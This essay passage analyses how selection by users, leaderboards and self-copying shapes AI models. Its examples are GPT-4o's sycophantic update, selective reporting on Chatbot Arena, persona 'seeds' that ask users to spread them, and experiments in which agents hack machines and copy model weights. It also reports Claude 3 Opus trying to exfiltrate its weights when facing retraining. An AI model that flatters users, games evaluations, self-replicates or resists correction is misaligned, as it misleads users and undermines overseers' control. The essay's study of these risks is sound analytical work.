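ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates such a model. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into a candidate. OpenAI evaluates the candidate with automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety checks, and hands-on use by staff who know how the company wants the model to behave. Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small group of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and habits.

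Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company picked a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and tested them with users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

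User approval therefore affected HH twice. User ratings were part of the reward in training, so they shaped its weights, and users' reactions then helped get it chosen over the other finalists.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25, and users soon complained that it praised everything. HH even told a user who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the business had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

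The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Engineers who test changes to training one at a time can miss a combination that rewards flattery. Suppose the reward is (1 − w) times the main signal plus w times user feedback, and flattery lowers the main signal by 0.1 and raises user feedback by 0.3. Flattery then changes the reward by 0.4w − 0.1, which is positive only if w is above 0.25. If w starts at 0.15 and two changes each add 0.08, either change alone brings w to 0.23, and flattery still slightly lowers the reward. Both changes together bring w to 0.31, and flattery raises the reward.

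The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing that training had optimized. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether through better answers or flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. That would help explain why people liked HH in the test but complained about it after release, since praise may be pleasant at first but become tiresome or harmful after many conversations.

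OpenAI wrote that its expert testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The accounts conflict on how clear the warning was, but in both, good results with users outweighed it.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

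That version, called GG internally, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates, including GG, were sycophantic. But GG was also better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. The flattery stayed, as correlated traits do, because it came in the same model as those skills.

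### What the company wanted

If OpenAI's goal was to help people, as it said, then HH gamed the company's tests. But OpenAI also needs people to return. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that engineers trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but daily use rose sharply. A person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump, in a passage that Low (2025) reposted.

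Tests of science and reasoning don't measure conversational manner, so some of that rise may reflect a real improvement. Still, approval and skill had clearly diverged. Engineers kept using the approval signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

Competition added to the pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company's newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company selecting models with that goal partly gets what it wants from a flattering chatbot, while the harm falls on users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Among hundreds of millions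 of users, some crises would coincide with chatbot use in any case, so we can't tell from these reports how much the model's behaviour raised the overall number.

These are real selectors with serious consequences, which is an advantage over a simulated market, but nobody ran the episode as an experiment on selection. An A/B test compares similar groups of users, so OpenAI probably had good evidence that HH made people return more often. It had much weaker evidence about why HH was flattering, because the update changed the use of ratings, memory and training data together. El and Zou's experiment, which trained models on a simulated audience's choices, isolates the effect of approval better but has no real customers.

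OpenAI could measure flattery in all the finalists from several past updates and check whether the versions it released flattered more than those it rejected. If they did, user preference was selecting for flattery at the A/B stage. If the released and rejected versions flattered equally, but more than copies trained without user ratings, the ratings in training would be the better explanation.

### A model that users fought to keep

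OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, a less validating model. In a public question session with Altman, many users asked for GPT-4o back. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours after a large number of requests from paying customers. It soon made GPT-4o available to subscribers again.

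OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o after feedback from some subscribers, who preferred its warmth and conversational style or needed time to move their work to another model. This is fairly direct evidence that attachment helped a model persist, although practical need and affection are hard to separate here. Without that feedback, GPT-4o would presumably have left ChatGPT about six months earlier than it did.

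OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, ending its reprieve. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) put at perhaps 100,000 people. Supporters of GPT-4o replied that the figure was misleading, because the system had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. The objection has some force, since counting only users who could choose the model would raise the share. But if one user in twenty had that choice, the share would still be only 2 percent.

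The campaign continued, but OpenAI didn't bring GPT-4o back. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the movement, counts 23,930 signatures on its main petition by October 2026. It also mentions a January 2026 analysis of almost 1,500 posts, which found that some supporters relied on the model for work and others saw it as a unique companion. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters.

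GPT-4o lasted longer in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reports that OpenAI switched off a group of older API models on October 23. The group included the first version of GPT-4o, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), which gives January 14, 2027 as the end date for the remaining text versions. A model can stay in use because nobody has updated the software that relies on it, even if users feel no affection for it.

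Some of what people liked about GPT-4o may persist in later models. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This is inheritance in Hendrycks's loose sense, since developers carried a trait over to new models without copying the old one. OpenAI's announcement doesn't establish how much flattery came with the warmth.

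In July 2026, as part of the campaign, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Publishing them would change the kind of selection involved, because anyone fond of that version could keep it running even after OpenAI retired it.

### Picking the best of 27

Users also select models through public votes. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. If two models' scores differ by D points, the higher-scoring one should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), leaving ties aside. A 17-point lead means winning about 52 percent of the time, and a 100-point lead about 64 percent.

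*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants privately and could then publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

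Publishing the best score from many variants inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score equals the true score plus an error from the limited number of votes. Suppose the errors for 27 equally good variants are independent and normally distributed. If Φ(m) is the probability that one error is below m standard errors, the probability that all 27 are below m is Φ(m)²⁷. This equals one half when Φ(m) is about 0.975, so the median of the highest error is about 1.95 standard errors. Its average is slightly larger, at 2.0 standard errors.

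Singh and colleagues' own scores had 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that error, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Roughly 1,200 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of 10, and 3,000 votes would reduce it to about 6.3.

| Identical variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess with about 1,200 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
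|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

The excess in this calculation comes entirely from the company publishing its luckiest result, not from gaming by any model. On average, it would disappear in a fresh test.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Chance could easily produce this 17-point gap, since two scores with standard errors of 10 differ by 11 points on average. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so voters may really have preferred one version.

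The paper's simulated gains are less reliable. Its summary reports an increase of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures could be right only if the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

### Luck fades but charm does not

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the real effect is small. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The two sides therefore disagree less about the effect of luck than their argument suggests, and much of the difference comes from the number of votes.

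Arena added that every company may test variants privately, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that scores for identical models agreed within the expected error. The last point is correct, but it doesn't address the complaint about choosing the higher score. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar objection to Arena's first response, arguing that letting companies publish their best result and withhold the rest gives them a strong incentive to game the leaderboard.

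Arena's better argument is that new votes soon correct the error. If a variant is selected on 1,200 votes that overrate it by 20 points by chance, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess in the combined score to about 7.5 points. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena said it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Counting only the new votes would remove the excess immediately.

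But new votes correct only for luck. If a variant wins because it sounds friendly and confident, new voters will tend to like it for the same reason, and its lead will last. Arena claims in its reply that any substantial rise in score must come from a better model, but this is true only if "better" means more popular with voters.

The model ranked on a leaderboard can differ from the one released to the public. Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, ranked second in April 2025, which confused users who found the public version worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* attributes the confusion to Meta's having entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which most people couldn't use.

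Companies can also train for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. Raising the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard isn't its leaderboard and that the test involved no human votes. So the experiment can't show how many points a company would gain on the real leaderboard, but it does show that a model can learn to score higher on a particular test without becoming much better in general.

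Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of that data, while 83 models with public weights shared less than a third. Companies receive more prompts when they enter more variants. They also receive more when their models rank highly, because Arena shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. A company that does well can then train its next models on more of the leaderboard's data, which passes the advantage on to them even if they share no weights with the old ones.

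### Characters that asked to be spread

Some users spread chatbot characters themselves. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes characters, or personas, that claimed to be self-aware and encouraged their users to "awaken" others. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because they wrote constantly about spirals. Their users posted "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer records meant to restore a particular persona. Some posted manifestos intended to get their ideas into the training data of future models.

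If the seeds work as intended, this is closer to the ecosystem setting than a company's choice between updates is. The inherited material is text, users decide what to copy, and nobody controls the whole process. The companies still control the models that most of these personas run on.

Lopez looked by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. This method finds only personas whose users post about them, so it may make spreading look more typical than it is. Lopez also lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as predictors. Measuring how strongly any of these predicts the behaviour would require a similar search among other ChatGPT users.

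Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, weeks before HH. Nearly all of these cases began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. Lopez suspects the rise was caused by an update on March 27, around the time OpenAI released GG, but also considers a memory feature introduced on April 10 as a possible cause.

A single model talking to many people could produce this pattern without any copying. If GPT-4o tended to drift towards themes of spirals and awakening in long conversations, thousands of users would meet similar personas independently. A mutation bias can similarly make a population look alike without selection. Lopez reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find elsewhere what they had taken to be their own insights. This counts against inheritance through seeds as the main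 cause.

There is some evidence that seeds work. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right sort. But Lopez judged the results informally and didn't compare the seeds with other mystical prompts, which might have worked just as well.

Seeds can sustain the personas on their own only if each seed leads, on average, to at least one equally successful new seed. For example, if ten people try a seed and it works for five, at least one of those five must post another. Otherwise the chain will tend to die out, and new cases must keep coming from the model itself. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably in August 2025 and thinks the likely reason was the removal of GPT-4o. That fits better with the model continually starting new cases than with seeds spreading unaided. However, new cases continued to appear, and some users moved their personas to other companies'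 models.

People may also have spread the prompts for ordinary reasons. A commenter on the essay argues that users who believed they had met a sentient being in trouble would naturally try to help it, and compares this to religious believers sharing scripture. Lopez accepts that many users acted from altruism and curiosity, but thinks the chatbots also encouraged them to overestimate their own importance. Lopez also thinks a persona could be harmful even if its user was glad to help it.

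Lopez considers whether the behaviour was a deliberate attempt at takeover but thinks it more likely that most of it emerged without malice. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the parasite comparison has so far been mainly descriptive and asks what it would predict.

Researchers could easily test the prediction that including a request to share a seed helps it spread. They could give volunteers either a real seed or a version that produces the same persona without the request, then count how many pass the prompt on. If the real seeds spread further, the request raises fitness. If both spread equally well, the request makes little difference, and people are sharing the persona because they like it or believe in it.

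## Can AI agents copy themselves without permission?

The spiral personas spread when users posted their seeds, and the companies could end most of them by changing or removing a model. An agent that could obtain computing power and copy itself would need neither users to spread it nor a company to run it. It could gain copies even if nobody liked its work, so persistence itself would become the fitness signal. This is the ecosystem setting, which both sides in the dispute over evolvable AI consider dangerous.

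People would still have some influence, because the owners of the computers would delete any copies they found. But people would no longer choose which agents reproduce, and deleting the copies that are easy to find favours copies that are hard to find, as in the audit example.

### The steps of replication

To replicate, an agent has to obtain computing resources, move its weights there, start a working copy and stay in operation. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests skills in these four areas. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

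RepliBench tested each task separately, which made the evaluation easier because the agents never had to complete the whole process. An agent that succeeds in 7 percent of attempts at a task has a 52 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If it had to complete four such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, it would succeed about once in 40,000 runs. Real agents can retry a step that fails, so they would do better than this, but only an end-to-end test can show how much better.

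### Copying onto a machine the agent may use

The first end-to-end results came from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, from December 2024, reported that one model copied itself in five of ten trials and another in nine of ten. A critical reading, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, accepts that the models copied themselves but notes that they didn't meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication, which requires more than copying.

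In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then tested 32 systems. Eleven copied themselves at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded seven times. With so few trials, the true success rates of those two could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 percent. One model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times.

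The agents had a lot of help. Their instructions were to replicate and included the credentials for a service that provided a suitable machine. The scripts for starting the model were already in the agent's folder. The agents still had to work out the order of the steps and install missing software. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could move the weights and start a copy. It did not test whether they could obtain resources against anyone's wishes or survive for long afterwards.

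### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, required agents to break into the target machine before copying a model onto it. The table shows how far some of the models got, leaving out runs in which they refused.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Moved the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
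| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

For the Claude models, breaking in was easier than producing a working copy. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, and Opus 4.5 moved them but seldom got the copy to respond. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, succeeded in 81 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33 percent of runs.

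However, only the open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of a Qwen model, because they had no access to their own. A commercial model would have to steal its weights from its developer before it could copy itself, which this experiment didn't test.

Refusals also lower the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a working copy in 7 percent of all runs, or 19 percent of those in which it cooperated. The 19 percent figure is the better guide to misuse, because anyone with an open model's weights can retrain it not to refuse.

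The agents received help here too. Air and colleagues told them to replicate, named the target and gave it a single flaw that was easy to exploit. The target had suitable graphics processors but no firewall or intrusion detection, and it stored its login details where an intruder could reach them. An outside security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared such test environments to "soft jelly". The criticism is fair, and Air and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their result is stronger evidence of what happens after a break-in than of how often a break-in would succeed.

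In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy broke into the next machine, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers had prepared the targets and ended the test after three copies. The test shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. When the researchers tested Qwen3.5-122B on each of the three stages separately, it succeeded in 19, 9 and 6 percent of cooperative runs. With one attempt at each stage, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

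A population of copies grows only if the average copy makes more than one new copy before someone deletes it. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds on a third of suitable targets. If it runs for ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, it makes 240 attempts. The population grows if more than about 1.3 percent of those attempts reach a suitable target. If server owners find each copy within a day, the threshold rises to about 13 percent. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle today is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with enough graphics processors, but they didn't test this.

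Ready-made tools can also make the copying step look easier than it is. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an AI-worm study in which agents completed the full attack about 37 percent of the time. Their 88 percent success rate at copying relied on helper tools prepared in advance.

### Anthropic's warning about cheap devices

Graphics processors may not remain an obstacle. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned on Anthropic's website, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small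 models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026.

According to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of the main test's five trials. This result is an upper bound because the devices' debugging ports required no password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. The model being spread had only 8 billion parameters, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, so GLM-5.2 was not copying its own weights.

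Zhou and Freeman also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. The test showed that cheap devices can run such a model. It didn't show that an agent could set it up, because the researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes.

They expect a replicator of this kind to take days to double its numbers. It would still be hard to shut down, because it would have no central machine to switch off. 量子位 mentions Kimwolf, a real network of over two million hijacked devices. If all of them were boxes like these, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model.

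### Whether agents try to copy themselves

Most of these agents were following instructions, so the tests measure what agents can do rather than what they tend to do. Air and colleagues report that measured self-replication capability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025 in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations, but the evaluations found no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate.

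AI systems have tried to copy themselves in experiments where they faced retraining or shutdown. In an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task detected a plan to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instructions. Researchers constructed these scenarios, so the results don't show how often a deployed agent would face a similar situation.

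An agent doesn't need a drive of its own to keep replicating. In the chain across four machines, each copy inherited the original prompt, which told it to attack the next machine and copy itself there. A person could start such a chain deliberately. Air and colleagues think even groups with few resources may soon be able to.

Companies have given AI agents' ability to copy themselves less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the capability thresholds for one of its sets of stronger safeguards in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not affect releases.

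### Copies without evolution

A thousand exact copies of a model can do harm, but selection can't act on them because they have no inherited differences. Some copies will last longer than others because their owners are less careful, but that luck doesn't change the weights they pass on.

The copies in Air and colleagues' experiment differed in small ways. Agents used various methods to transfer the model and set up its files differently each time. This variation could make copies harder to detect with a single rule. The differences would matter for evolution only if later copies inherited them and some versions survived better, and the experiment measured neither.

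Prompts could provide more useful variation. Suppose copies rewrote their prompts before passing them on, and one wording never led to a refusal while the others did 62 percent of the time, the refusal rate of Qwen3.5-122B on the first target. Other things being equal, copies with that wording would leave about 2.6 times as many successors, so the model's safety training would select for prompts that get around it.

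The best evidence of heritable improvement comes from Anthropic's study. 量子位 reports that when agents passed debugging notes to the next generation, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. The notes are an acquired trait that later copies inherit.

This improvement doesn't require selection. If every agent leaves notes, success can rise even though no lineage outcompetes another, and the change would appear in the mutation term of the Price equation. Selection could act on the notes if only some lineages had them. If the number of copies were proportional to these success rates, lineages with notes would grow 1.87 times as fast per generation and go from 1 percent of the population to half in about seven generations. Researchers could test this by letting both kinds of lineage compete for a limited number of devices, though they would also need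 a neutral control.

Staying in operation is the step that selection would act on, but it is the least tested. Pan and colleagues checked that copies responded, and Air and colleagues stopped their chain while its last copy was still working. Neither experiment had defenders who hunted for the copies over several generations, so there was no chance to see whether some copies survived better than others.

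Agents can also copy themselves without moving any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and use a language model that runs elsewhere. They are far easier to copy than a large model, and a small edit to the text can change how they behave, so selection can easily act on them. But they depend more on outside resources. If such an agent uses a company's model, the company can cut it off, so humans still have a say in which agents survive.

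### Viruses and worms

Boudry expects an arms race with feral AI, based on the history of computer viruses and worms, which he calls a "decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software". They have circulated since the 1980s without taking over the internet, which now connects billions of machines.

The history is good evidence that self-copying alone doesn't lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because most viruses and worms lack useful heritable variation. Most computer viruses don't mutate, as Boudry and Friederich note in their paper, though Boudry has also described viruses and worms as "constantly mutating". Polymorphic viruses change the appearance of their code with each copy to avoid detection, but what the code does stays the same. When a virus gains a new ability, it is usually because a person has written a new version. So we would expect decades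 without open-ended evolution even if self-copying programs that could improve themselves would evolve readily.

The comparison with worms is weaker for an agent that can rewrite its own code and instructions. An ordinary worm stops spreading to machines once their owners fix the flaw it uses, but such an agent can look for another flaw. It can also adapt to hardware that its author never considered. In Anthropic's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Security fixes would still work, but possibly for less time.

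Other differences favour the defenders. A worm can be a few kilobytes long, while the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Moving and running them causes large file transfers and unusual processor use, which security software can look for. Agents can change a prompt or a script in seconds, but improving their weights requires training, which needs far more computing power. A lineage might therefore quickly become better at spreading and hiding without becoming more intelligent, unless it replaced its model with a newer one from the internet.

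A reader discussing the essay with Boudry argues that selection may also make self-copying AI less harmful. A parasite that depends on its host gains nothing from killing it, and people would try harder to remove an AI that antagonised them. This is plausible for an AI that needs people's cooperation, but a copy on a hijacked television box depends mainly on the box. Selection would favour copies that use too little of the box's processing power for the owner to notice. That would limit the harm to the owner, but not necessarily to the people the agent attacks or deceives from there.

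Boudry's comparison gives reason to expect that defenders will fight back and often win, but it can't show that the programs they face will change as little as ordinary computer worms do.

### What has happened outside tests

The copying in all these experiments took place on machines that researchers had prepared. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman, who wrote in October 2026, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They were judging what models can do rather than surveying what is running on the internet.

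Agents have acted beyond the limits of their tests in real incidents. Anthropic reports that a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July got further by breaking into another company's systems. Such access could give an agent the resources for a copy, but the agent replicates only if it also moves a model there and gets it running.

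If investigators found a self-copying agent on the internet, they could compare the prompts, notes and code on different machines. Identical files on every machine would suggest copying without evolution. Differences between the files would be evidence of evolution if new copies inherited them and some versions consistently outlasted others.

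## Design choices that limit gaming

Outside tests, people still decide how most AI agents reproduce. They choose the score, how strongly to select on it, what to do with agents they catch cheating, and who may make copies. All of these choices can limit gaming, but they usually cost money or reduce performance.

### Objective scores

Harris proposes using performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment, to choose which AIs reproduce. An agent then can't get copied by charming people, because their opinions don't affect the choice. Praise would not have helped HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT, if OpenAI had chosen among its finalists purely by their mathematics scores.

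Harris accepts that reward hacking would remain. Sakana's kernels, agent 114 and Avida's organisms all got past automated checks, and the last two did so by deception in the functional sense.

The advice is still useful because an agent that has become good at fooling people can use that skill on anyone it interacts with, while a trick that exploits one checking program probably has fewer uses elsewhere.

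Objective scoring works best where a complete check exists, as with a formal proof. Elsewhere, a selector that counts only what a program can measure will not reward anything else. For example, accuracy collapsed in the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents only for tokens.

### Scoring several traits, and keeping some tests back

Paying for accuracy as well would help in that market only if the charge per token were low enough relative to the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 100 units, a wrong one earns nothing, and each token costs c units. The careful agents that evolved in the accuracy market were right 94 percent of the time and wrote 443 tokens, so they would earn an average of 94 − 443c a round. The terse agents from the token market, which were right 10 percent of the time and wrote 160 tokens, would earn 10 − 160c. Careful agents do better only if c is below about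 0.3. At the original charge of 1 unit per token, both would lose money but the terse agents would lose less, so accuracy would probably still collapse.

A weighted sum also lets an agent make up for a bad trait with a good one. A minimum standard for each trait prevents this but removes any pressure to exceed the minimum. Each new measure gives agents something else to game.

Hendrycks suggests a more elaborate way of combining values, an automated "moral parliament". Each moral theory gets simulated delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the AI follows the result. This should make it harder for one value to crowd out the rest. However, an AI rewarded for winning the parliament's approval could learn to game the delegates, just as bidders learned to please GPT-4o.

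No score can cover every trait, so developers also need held-out tests, which never influence selection. If the selected agents improve on the scored test but not on the held-out one, the gap shows that luck or gaming raised their scores, as happened with the winner of the Polyglot search.

A held-out test fails if it has the same flaw as the scored test, or if people start using it to choose agents. A developer who releases the finalist with the best held-out score will tend to overrate that agent, as happens when developers privately test several versions on a leaderboard and publish only the best score.

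### How strongly to select

Selecting lightly on a flawed score can do much more good than harm. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scorer keeps the highest-scoring one.

The usual measure of how hard this selects is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rank the model's possible answers by score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. Ordinary answers are spread evenly between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n,

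KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. It grows slowly, reaching only about 10 when n is 60,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this pressure affects real quality. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, which the researchers used to train and check smaller "proxy" models. They then selected answers by proxy score and scored the results with the gold model.

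The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain from best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with n up to 60,000.

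The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, sampling 16 answers gives 90 percent of the greatest possible gain, so anyone unsure where the peak is loses little by stopping well before it.

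The proxies must have systematically misjudged the answers that scored highest, because ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If a proxy's score were quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, harder selection would bring smaller and smaller gains but never a loss.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty to training worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

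Training without a separate reward model does not prevent gaming. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same overoptimization curve in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the problem.

### Finding the place to stop

Recent work has made the stopping point easier to estimate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their theory treats each answer's true quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain cannot exceed

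σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Once K exceeds the logarithm, raising K further cannot raise this ceiling. If p is 0.001, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 3.6 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise the ceiling only to 4.2. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a formula of this kind explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. However, the gold model labelled answers sampled from a fixed model, so no agent was trying to exploit the proxy's weaknesses.

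Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. That makes it fairly easy to search for the best stopping point, as their algorithm, HedgeTune, does. But HedgeTune needs true scores for some of the answers, so a developer with no trustworthy measurements can't tell when to stop.

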